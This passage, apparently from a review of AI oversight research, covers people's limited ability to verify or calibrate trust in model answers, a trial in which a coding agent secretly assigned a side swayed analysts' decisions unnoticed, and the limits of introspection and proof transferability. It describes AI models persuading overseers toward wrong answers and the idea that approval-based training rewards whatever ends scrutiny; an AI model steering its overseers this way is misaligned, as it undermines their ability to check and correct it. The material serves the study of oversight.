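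The recovery rates for the puzzles call for caution because each is based on 20 people, with four model mistakes per person. The comparison is between 13 recoveries out of 80 and 30 out of 80. The two groups also solved different puzzles. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probabilities came from a network built for such puzzles, and the researchers chose ten puzzles for each group so that its model would be right on six. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot. For the LSAT result, the paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery, which is probably an error. The gap in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence for the gap in recovery is weaker.

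Several things could explain the difference between the two tasks, if it is real. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a reader has to translate a written explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes and positions, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. The LSAT explanations also came from a newer model, ChatGPT-5, and may have been better. The probabilities were less informative on the LSAT questions, because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

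The two prompts also differed. The researchers asked the model to explain its chosen answer to the puzzles, but to write a sentence or two on each of the four choices for the LSAT questions. Students who read the LSAT explanations could therefore compare the model's case for its answer with what it wrote about the alternatives.

The puzzle study also provides a real example of accuracy rising while recovery falls. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the model had decided whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and the student had decided in all other cases. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, while recovery would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%.

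### Explanations that make an answer easier to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) had already offered a reason for such mixed results. It argued that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps her verify the answer. Suppose a model reports that a maze has a way out. Without more information, she must either trust the model or solve the maze herself. If the model draws the path, she can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding a path.

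A check like this is useful even when the model is poor. In one of their examples, a model identifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let a person tell with certainty when it is right. She accepts those answers and identifies the other images herself. If she is right 80% of the time when she works alone, her accuracy becomes:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

She gains two points from a model that is wrong nine times out of ten. But if a drawn path crosses a wall, the maze check shows only that this path fails. The maze may still have another way out.

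Most explanations in earlier research did not permit such a check. They highlighted the words or features that had most influenced the model. If a model calls a film review positive, highlighted praise shows why, but the reader could still miss that the review ends by calling the film terrible. By contrast, a reader can verify an answer about Einstein's birthplace from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. Fok and Weld therefore consider it more important, for a single decision, that an explanation lets the reader verify the answer than that it is faithful to the model's reasoning.

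Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier results to support the argument. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the model's answer, people and the model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the model's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, so later experiments are a better test.

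The income and exam predictions fit their argument well. A dozen facts about a student do not settle whether the student will pass, so no explanation based on those facts could have let anyone verify the prediction. The fact-checking results mostly fit too. When people rejected a wrong explanation from GPT-3.5, they most often did so because it contradicted itself, which a reader can check without any other source. For example, one explanation described as false the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave those same places of death and burial.

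When the model was wrong, people who saw both its explanation and the Wikipedia paragraphs were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the paragraphs. They did worse even though they had the same paragraphs to check the claims against and spent slightly longer on each one. Each group had only 16 people, so the difference may not be real. If it is, giving people the means to check a claim is not enough, because a persuasive explanation can influence how they read the evidence beside it.

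The LSAT result fits Fok and Weld's argument least well. They had classed written explanations of LSAT answers as not allowing verification, because an earlier study found no benefit from adding them to a confidence score. Cohen and colleagues then found that accuracy was 24 points higher with the model's explanation than with its answer only. Their study had no group that answered the LSAT questions unaided, so it cannot show that people and model together beat people alone.

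Another maze in Fok and Weld's paper suggests how the argument might still hold. It has three exits, and a person has to decide which is nearest. Fok and Weld predicted that showing a path to one exit would not help, since the person would still have to find the others, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would, because the person could compare their lengths. The LSAT explanations covered every choice and the puzzle explanations covered one, which matches the prediction. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to give both kinds of explanation for the same questions and say beforehand which kind allows verification. Otherwise, anyone could defend the argument against any result by calling an explanation verifiable only after it had worked.

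### Overseers who never learn the truth

An overseer who cannot verify individual answers might still learn from experience how far to trust a model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each and answered those five again.

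The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. The first four questions established its track record. In the third experiment, which had 420 students, it was either right on all four or wrong on all four. The fifth question was one the student had answered correctly and was very sure about (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. The figures show how often students who talked with the assistant gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

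| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, the students trusted the assistant with the good record far more. Without feedback, they followed the assistant that had always been wrong 48% of the time and the one with the good record 38% of the time. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.351), so the students did not necessarily prefer the worse assistant, but there is no sign that its four mistakes made them less likely to follow it.

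The assistant persuaded people far more often when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, and the assistant answered it correctly about half the time. Without feedback, participants adopted its answer 90% of the time if it had been right on the first four questions and 89% of the time if it had been wrong. With feedback, the figures were 95% and 61%, so most people who were unsure still accepted the assistant's answer after seeing it make four mistakes in a row.

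People noticed some of the mistakes. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with students who got no feedback on the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But their doubt did not carry over to the fifth question. In the second experiment, participants without feedback also followed the good and the bad assistant equally on the fifth question, although they rated the bad one as wrong more often in a survey afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

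The same experiment shows how much the argument added to the bare answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint giving the supposedly correct answer. Without feedback, they switched to the hinted answer 25% of the time when it was right and 32% of the time when it was wrong. Compared with the hint alone, conversation raised acceptance of right answers by 56 percentage points and of wrong answers by 16. This partly supports Fok and Weld, because the argument helped students tell right answers from wrong ones, but it also made the wrong answers more convincing.

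That ability to tell right from wrong depended on how sure people already were. Across the four experiments, a participant who was 90% sure of an answer was about 17 points more likely to be persuaded by a true argument than by a false one. For someone who was 50% sure, the difference was about one point. Enjoying effortful thinking modestly predicted resistance to persuasion, but self-reported expertise in the subject did not. An overseer whose model is better than she is at the task will often be closer to 50% sure than to 90%.

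The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. The model got people to agree with it 83% of the time, while the human advisers got people to agree with them 65% of the time. On the final question, the model succeeded 90% of the time when its earlier answers had all been right and 55% when only half had been. For the human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their explanations were often poor even when their answers were right, so they may not have received credit for being right.

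In all four experiments, participants earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations. As in the persuasion experiments, the researchers also told the models what to argue for. A paid reviewer who uses the same model for months might learn more, if she finds out which answers were wrong.

Overseers often don't find out whether a model's answer was right. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult AI about things they don't know, that results may come late or have several causes, and that some questions never get a clear answer. The engineer who approved the forty-page analysis of the payment failure may hear nothing more if the service keeps running, even if the real fault was in the network and went away by itself. If she approves a hundred such analyses and hears nothing more, she may feel she knows the model well, but she has had no way to learn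 how reliable it is.

Her company could give her some feedback by having other engineers reproduce a random sample of the failures she has ruled on and telling her the results. That would help her stop trusting a bad model, but it could also make her more likely to accept a good model's rare mistakes. In the third experiment, students who learned that the assistant had been right four times gave up a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who never learned it. If the model is right 99 times out of 100, most of the feedback she receives will give her more reason to trust it.

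## Can people tell what convinced them?

An overseer who rarely learns whether a model was right could still examine her own reasons for believing it. Her company could ask what persuaded her and recheck any approval that depended on the model's advice. This works only if people know what persuaded them, and experiments since the 1970s suggest that they often don't. In October 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which professionals let an AI agent settle most of an analysis, then rarely mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

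### A trial with fifty analysts

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people who hand work to an agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions. They expect the agent to write the code and run the analysis while they decide what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of actions.

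Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3 to 4% before it would extend the service, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

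The analysts had to make four decisions that competent people could have made differently. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare enrolled farms with the rest, adjusting for known differences | Compare how much each group changed over time |
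| Which farms the estimate covers | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Every farm equally |

Choices like these can decide the recommendation. Suppose the service raises crop yield per hectare by 6% and operating cost per hectare by 4%. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 1.9%, since 1.06 / 1.04 ≈ 1.019. An analyst who measures yield per hectare would recommend extending the service, while one who measures yield per unit of cost would recommend ending it, though neither has made a mistake.

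Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option each analyst's agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account, explains that hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to abandon it if the data clearly pointed the other way.

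### How far the analysts followed the coin

The analysts chose the option that the agent favoured in 86% of the four analytical decisions. If the agent had had no influence, they would have matched the coin about half the time. Some of the 86% would have chosen the same option anyway, so the better measure is how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent opposed it:

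0.86 − (1 − 0.86) = 0.72

Assuming that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, about 72 of every 100 decisions would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably affect how far people followed the agent, although a trial with 50 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

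The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured a recommendation, analysts were 17 points more likely to make it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's lean also made them 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, though this could be chance too (p = 0.110).

The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly. The coin flips for the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. KIberblick concludes that whoever steers the intermediate steps also steers the result. This is plausible, because the earlier decisions determine the estimate that an analyst compares with the board's threshold. But Herdagdelen and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and it covers only about fifty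 recommendations.

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registering a plan before any data exist prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which would appear in almost any reasonable analysis. It would matter more if someone wanted to treat the recommendation result (p = 0.069) as nearly proven.

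The agent also made the analyses better. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without it had a serious flaw in the method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A company that reviewed the reports for errors would therefore have good reason to keep the agent. Its review would not reveal the agent's influence, because both options in each decision were acceptable.

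This is a loss of independence and, for the same reason, not overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without telling it which side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that teams using the same model could therefore reach a false consensus, which could also weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

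### Persuaded, or just going along?

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the agent had been assigned a side. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

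Herdagdelen and colleagues say that participants may have been persuaded by the agent or simply gone along with it. An analyst who was persuaded would probably make the same choice next week without the agent. One who went along may have found both options acceptable and had no reason to argue.

The results partly support both readings. Many analysts gave up a side they had already taken, which suggests persuasion. But in 39% of the decisions, analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers think many analysts had not yet formed a view of their own. Giving the same analysts a second dataset a week later, without the agent, would help separate the two readings, because analysts who had only gone along would have no reason to repeat the agent's choices.

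It is also unclear how much of the agent's influence the analysts failed to notice. Professionals justifying a statistical method normally explain its merits, not who suggested it. An analyst who writes that comparing changes over time removes fixed differences between farms has justified the method properly, even if she read that sentence on her screen an hour earlier. So the 15% figure shows that written justifications hide the agent's influence, but not that the analysts were unaware of it.

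The question about ownership is more direct, but it was about the recommendation, where the agent's own influence was weakest. An analyst who said the recommendation was more her own may have been right about that last step but forgotten how much the earlier steps had contributed. Nearly half of the analysts did not rate the recommendation as more their own. The trial therefore cannot fully establish KIberblick's headline that professionals follow the agent without noticing.

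The trial may overstate the influence of an ordinary agent, which has no hidden instruction to take a side. The data were synthetic, the analysts knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. On the other hand, the agent influenced the analysts without deception, by arguing for one option and seldom explaining why a competent analyst might choose the other.

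### Explaining a choice after the fact

Psychologists studied the difference between what influences people and the reasons they give long before AI agents existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone said no when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered.

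Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by judging what would be a plausible cause. A shopper knows that people choose stockings for their knit or sheerness, so she gives one of those as her reason. If they are right, someone who did not take part should give much the same explanation, because they know the same theories about shopping.

Nisbett and Bellows tested whether people can tell what influenced their judgments in *Verbal Reports About Causal Influences on Social Judgments* (1977). Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied details such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women then rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected them. For most ratings, their reports matched outsiders' guesses better than the measured effects. Their reports were accurate for ratings of intelligence,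 perhaps because everyone knows that a good academic record suggests intelligence.

In choice-blindness experiments, people explained choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13% of 354 such rounds. They detected no more than 26% in total, including swaps they later said they had suspected.

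When the photograph they had chosen was switched for another, many participants gave reasons that could not have played any part in their choice. One cited a liking for earrings, although the woman they had originally chosen wore none. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared explanations for switched and unswitched photographs and found few differences, so a listener would have had little chance of telling a real reason from an invented one.

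A similar trick worked with moral opinions, which people may care about more than which of two strangers is prettier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people rate statements in a survey, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

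The analysts in Anthropic's trial were not blind in this sense, because they mostly remembered what they had decided. They resemble the estate agents in Northcraft and Neale's *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987). The agents toured a house in Tucson, Arizona, and received ten-page information packets that differed only in the asking price and the figures that depended on it. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 estimated the house's value at $67,811 on average, while those who saw $83,900 estimated $75,190. The difference between the average estimates was 41% of the difference between the asking prices.

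Students who did the same task were about as strongly affected. Requarth (2026) points out in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that the students admitted the asking price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it. The agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, cited the house's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Only 21 agents took part in the first experiment, spread over four asking prices, so the 41% is rough. It was reasonable to give the price some weight, since sellers usually know something about what their house is worth, but the agents were wrong about how they had reached their valuations.

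### When people report their reasons accurately

Critics rejected the most pessimistic conclusions from this research. They reanalysed the figures from the job applicant study and found clear evidence that the women could tell what had influenced them. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and urged researchers to find out when people can report them.

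The stocking experiment has another explanation. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggest that shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it was no worse than the best so far. This rule often selects the last pair. A shopper who followed it would be right to say that she had compared quality and to deny that she had chosen the pair for its position, because position, the cause the researchers had asked about, was not part of her reasoning.

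In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, Hurlburt (1990) treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of how polarised views of introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon held that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they solve a problem, for instance by thinking aloud. Reports become less reliable when someone asks later, or asks about causes the person never attended to, because people then infer the answer.

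Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people are sometimes right about their reasons. They expected people to report an influence accurately when it is easy to notice and a plausible cause of the response. The agent's advice in Anthropic's trial met both conditions, since it was written on the screen and people often follow advice. On this theory, many analysts could have acknowledged the agent's influence if asked whether its advice affected each decision.

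The asking price also met both conditions, but the estate agents still denied that it influenced them, possibly because their professional theory of how experts value houses left out the seller's price. An analyst who believes that experts choose methods on their merits has a similar theory. She may sincerely deny that the AI agent influenced her, particularly if her job depends on independent judgement.

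If the engineer who approved a forty-page analysis of a payment failure had said her thoughts aloud as she read, a colleague could have learned which passage ended her doubts about the network. A colleague who waited until the next morning to ask what had convinced her may get an answer she has reconstructed from what usually convinces engineers.

### The feeling of understanding

If an overseer was convinced because everything seemed clear, even a true report of that might be of little use. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, found that people overestimate their understanding of how everyday devices work. In the first of 12 studies, 16 graduate students rated their understanding of 48 things, such as a zip, a cylinder lock and a helicopter, from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how some of them worked and rated themselves again. Their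 ratings fell, and a question that required knowledge of the mechanism exposed further gaps.

Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker or absent when people rated their knowledge of facts, procedures or the plots of films. One reason they give is that people can easily explain a device with visible parts while looking at it, so they mistake what they can see for what they know. A long analysis on a screen could have the same effect, though they did not test written explanations. The engineer can find an answer to any question about the database while she has the forty pages open, and her colleague's question in the corridor is the first she has to answer without them.

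In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why such a feeling can do harm. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a signal that they have thought about a matter enough. Nguyen suggests they use the feeling of clarity. This is usually sensible, because real understanding makes thinking easier. Someone who understands a subject can sort new cases, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on.

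But an explanation can produce this ease without the understanding. A system of thought that readily explains every new case feels clear to its users, and they stop examining it before they find its flaws. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the simple numerical targets of bureaucracies. Someone who wants to mislead also has an advantage over someone who wants to inform, because an account that doesn't have to be accurate can be as tidy as its author likes.

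Nguyen wrote about manipulators, but the argument also applies when no one is trying to manipulate. Training a model on reviewers' approval can reward it for whatever makes them stop asking questions. A correct analysis and a wrong one could feel equally clear to the engineer, so she cannot use that feeling to judge whether she has checked enough.

Nguyen's account is a philosophical argument, not an experimental result. Anthropic's trial is compatible with it, since analysts often settled a decision without asking for the other side. They may also have stopped because they had only an hour or because both options looked acceptable. A direct test would have to vary how clear an explanation feels, keep its content the same, and measure how long people keep looking for errors.

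### A reason that came from the model

Suppose the engineer prepares better for the next review. When her colleague asks why the fault was not in the network, she replies that the database stopped accepting connections four minutes before the first network alarm. She has given a reason, but she may be repeating the model's sentence from page 12, and she may have made up her mind on page 3 because of the confident summary.

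Whether her reason is good, whether it convinced her and whether she reached it without the model are separate questions. To decide about the repair, her colleague only needs to know whether the reason is good, and he can check the two times in the logs himself. If he wants to predict what she will approve next month, he needs to know what convinced her, because a reviewer who is persuaded by confident summaries will approve more of them. If he wants to count her approval as a second opinion, he needs to know whether she would have reached the same view without the model's argument.

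A written justification helps with the first of these but reveals little about the other two. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts gave defensible reasons for defensible choices, even though the coin flip had determined most of those choices. Requarth describes a related difficulty for experts, who may be good at noticing that a particular suggestion is wrong without noticing that their view of the whole problem has shifted. A person can reject several of a model's suggestions and still accept the model's framing of the question.

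Warning overseers about this may not help much. Requarth recounts a study published in March 2026 in which people wrote essays on disputed issues, such as the death penalty, with a biased autocomplete tool. Their attitudes moved in the direction of its bias, and most did not notice. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards removed the effect. *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn's review of research on the limits of introspection, suggests that people can learn more about themselves by observing their own behaviour and considering how others see them. An overseer could apply this by recording her views before and after she consults the model.

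The remedies proposed after the trial partly follow this approach. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents point out each judgement call as it comes up, give the best argument for every option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. They also advise organisations to identify which decisions need a person's own judgement and to set aside time for them. KIberblick recommends that people note which way they lean before writing a prompt, and record which alternatives came from the agent and which they examined themselves.

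Asking for the user's view first would make the influence visible, because an auditor could compare the earlier note with the final choice instead of relying on the analyst's memory of why she changed her mind. It would not remove the influence, since many analysts switched even after taking a side.

Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to say how the conclusion would change under other choices. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and a coding agent could run them all. If the estimated gain exceeds the board's threshold in all 16, the agent's choices on those decisions did not affect the recommendation. If it exceeds the threshold in only eight, the recommendation depends on those choices, and the analyst has to defend them even though she may not have made them herself.

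## When is it reasonable to rely on a conclusion one cannot justify to others?

An overseer who cannot say what convinced her may still have good grounds for her belief. People often rely on conclusions they could not defend to a colleague, such as a doctor's diagnosis. Philosophers have studied the question most precisely in mathematics, where one can sometimes calculate how likely a method is to approve a false claim. Some very reliable methods give their user nothing that would convince anyone else.

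### A test that convinces only the tester

A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself. The standard ways of testing whether a very large number is prime are slow, so people often use the Miller–Rabin test, which runs rounds of a quick calculation, each with a number picked at random. A prime passes every round, while an odd composite number, which has other divisors, passes a round with probability at most 1/4.

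For example, to test whether 91 is prime, the tester picks a number from 2 to 89 in each round, raises it to the 45th power, and finds the remainder after dividing by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would always be 1 or 90. Picking 2 leaves a remainder of 57, which proves that 91 is composite (it is 7 × 13). But picking 10 leaves a remainder of 90, so that round fails to detect that 91 is composite. Of the 88 possible picks, 16 (about 18%) fail to detect it.

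Now suppose that an odd number with 300 digits passes twenty rounds. The chance that a composite number would do so is at most:

(1/4)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion

The tester should also allow for how rare primes are. Only about one in 345 odd numbers of that size is prime, so the odds were 344 to 1 against before she started. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the chance of a false pass:

344 × (1/4)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 3.2 billion

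If a number passes twenty rounds of a primality test, each using a number the tester chose at random, she is entitled to be nearly certain that it is prime. A colleague who reads her record is not entitled to the same confidence, even if he repeats all twenty calculations and finds them correct, because he has to trust that she chose her numbers at random. Someone who wanted to pass off 91 as prime could publish rounds using only 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and the eleven other numbers that fail to show it is composite, and every calculation would be correct.

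*Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. More generally, a justification is transferable if its content alone would convince another competent person, without trust in whoever passes it on. The twenty rounds fail this standard because the reader also needs to know how the tester produced them. Agreeing on a fixed list of picks, such as successive digits of π, would not solve the problem, because an author could then search for a composite number that passes with that list.

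Easwaran was answering *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis 2002), which examined why mathematicians use only deductive proofs to establish results. As Easwaran recounts the argument, mathematicians accept some proofs that are much more likely to contain an error than a primality test is to give a wrong answer. For example, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to about 10,000 pages by dozens of people, and no single person had followed all of it. If mathematicians accept such a proof, Fallis argued, they have no good reason to reject a test with a one-in-a-billion chance of error.

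Easwaran argues that transferability benefits the community. A mathematician working alone would lose nothing by relying on the primality test. But when others can inspect every published argument, they can find old mistakes as standards improve, and nobody needs special authority. Similarly, an overseer who only wants the right answer needs a reliable method, but an organisation that may have to reopen her decisions also needs a record that others can assess.

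### Rerunning a test and repairing a proof

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies to Easwaran that readers of a mathematical paper don't need to confirm which numbers the tester picked, because that is a historical fact. They need only the claim that the number is prime and the method for testing it, which they can run with their own random picks. Readers of ordinary proofs also fill in steps for themselves. If a proof mentions that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader will cross-multiply and another will compare decimals.

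Easwaran had anticipated part of this. He accepts that probabilistic proofs are reproducible, like good experiments, but argues that a reader who reruns the test creates new evidence and does not receive the author's argument. He leaves open whether mathematicians should insist on more than reproducibility. Fallis also replied that the community's goals matter, but that transferability does not explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely.

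Jackson's point is more useful for oversight. A colleague who can easily run twenty rounds himself doesn't have to trust the tester's report. But this works only because each run is a new test of the same claim. If the engineer who approved a forty-page analysis of a payment failure invited her colleague to question the model himself, he might be convinced for the same bad reasons.

Transferability also conflicts with the way mathematicians treat proofs that contain mistakes. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, included incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Other mathematicians repaired them using his methods and still credit him with the proof. But a reader could not have become convinced from the papers alone, because she would first have had to find and fix the errors. So either mathematicians were wrong to accept such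 proofs, or an acceptable proof does not have to be fully transferable.

One solution is to relax transferability so that competent readers must still be able to examine every step, but not every step has to be right. The first requirement rules out the list of supposedly random numbers. Mistakes are acceptable as long as the argument is correct in outline and experts can repair it with existing techniques. An organisation could reasonably hold its overseers to the same standard, since a colleague can find and correct a mistake in a recorded reason.

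### Convinced, with nothing to show for it

Cryptographers design methods that convince one person without giving her evidence that would convince others. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The usual illustration is a cave that forks just inside the entrance into left and right passages. The passages meet at the back, where a locked door opens only for someone who says a secret word. Peter claims to know the word, and Vera wants to find out whether he does without learning it herself.

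Vera waits outside while Peter walks down whichever passage he likes. She then comes to the fork, tosses a coin and calls out "left" or "right", and Peter has to return by that passage. If he knows the word, he can always do so, because he can go through the door when he needs to. If he doesn't, he can do so only when he is already in the passage she names, which happens half the time. His chance of getting through twenty rounds is:

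(1/2)²⁰ = 1 in 1,048,576

Suppose Vera films all twenty rounds and shows the film to a friend. The friend sees Peter come out of the correct passage every time, but has no reason to be convinced. Peter and Vera could have agreed on the calls beforehand, or they could have filmed about forty rounds in which Peter guessed and cut the twenty or so he got wrong. Vera can rule out both because she tossed the coin and saw every round.

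Vera's belief is therefore sound, but she cannot transfer her justification to her friend. She can explain her reason, which rests on the procedure and the odds, but she cannot prove that she followed the procedure. An overseer who tests randomly chosen parts of a model's work is in a similar position, and her record is stronger evidence if someone else controls the random choice.

*Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (Artemov and Protopopescu, 2016) counts beliefs like Vera's as knowledge. It distinguishes having a proof from having verified that a proof exists. Someone who finds a cut in her backpack and her wallet missing knows that somebody stole it, though she cannot say who. Similarly, most mathematicians know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true but could not prove it. No general method can turn such a verification into a proof.

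### Proofs that anyone can recheck

A machine-checked proof, by contrast, is easy to pass on as a justification even if nobody understands it. Anyone can rerun the proof checker on a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Easwaran thought computer proofs were transferable in principle but treated them as a borderline case, because the reader relies on a computer for steps she has not followed. Still, the reader doesn't need to know how anyone found the proof or whether they were honest.

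This matters more now that AI models produce proofs faster than people can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of results from an internal model. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%, and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

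OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and correcting statements or clarifying assumptions in others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had affected three papers and expected people to find more. Leech and colleagues consider 14 repairs normal for research at the frontier of mathematics, which fits the view that acceptable proofs may need fixing.

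A proof checker rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, even if every human reader would have missed the error, but it can't detect a wrong sign in the statement of the theorem because it has no access to what the author meant.

An invented example shows how a proof checker can accept a proof of the wrong statement. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might translate it into Lean as the claim that, beyond any given size, there are two different primes p and q for which p − q is less than 3. But when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. Any two different primes therefore satisfy the condition if p is the smaller, since 11 − 101, for example, counts as 0. The checker would accept a short, valid proof of this claim, but the proof would not establish the twin prime conjecture.

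To catch such a mistake, a mathematician must read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and check that the file adds no unproved assumptions. This is usually far less work than following the proof, but it requires someone who knows both the problem and the formal language. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They also complained that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Without the rest, it is harder to study how the model works, but the missing prompts don't affect whether a checked proof is valid.

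### Relying on other people's knowledge

Most conclusions people rely on have no calculated error rate and no program that can check them. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that someone can still be rational in believing a claim if she has good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons to believe it, even if she cannot assess or understand those reasons.

Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists worked for perhaps 50 person-years to collect the data, and five groups divided up the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the paper. If knowing a result required having all the evidence for it, none of the 99 knew the result they reported. Hardwig offers two ways to avoid that conclusion. Either a person can know something without having the evidence,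 or the group knows it but no member knows it alone.

Hardwig also claims that a person who trusts an expert has no evidence for the expert's conclusion, only evidence that the expert knows the subject. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes this. Whichever view is right, the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's. If the expert turns out to have had no reasons, the layperson loses theirs, and so does everyone else who trusted the same expert.

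Hardwig concludes from this dependence that a rational layperson should normally defer to the expert, because only the expert is competent to judge whether the layperson's objections are good ones. This might seem to require an overseer to accept any output from an AI model that is better at the task than she is.

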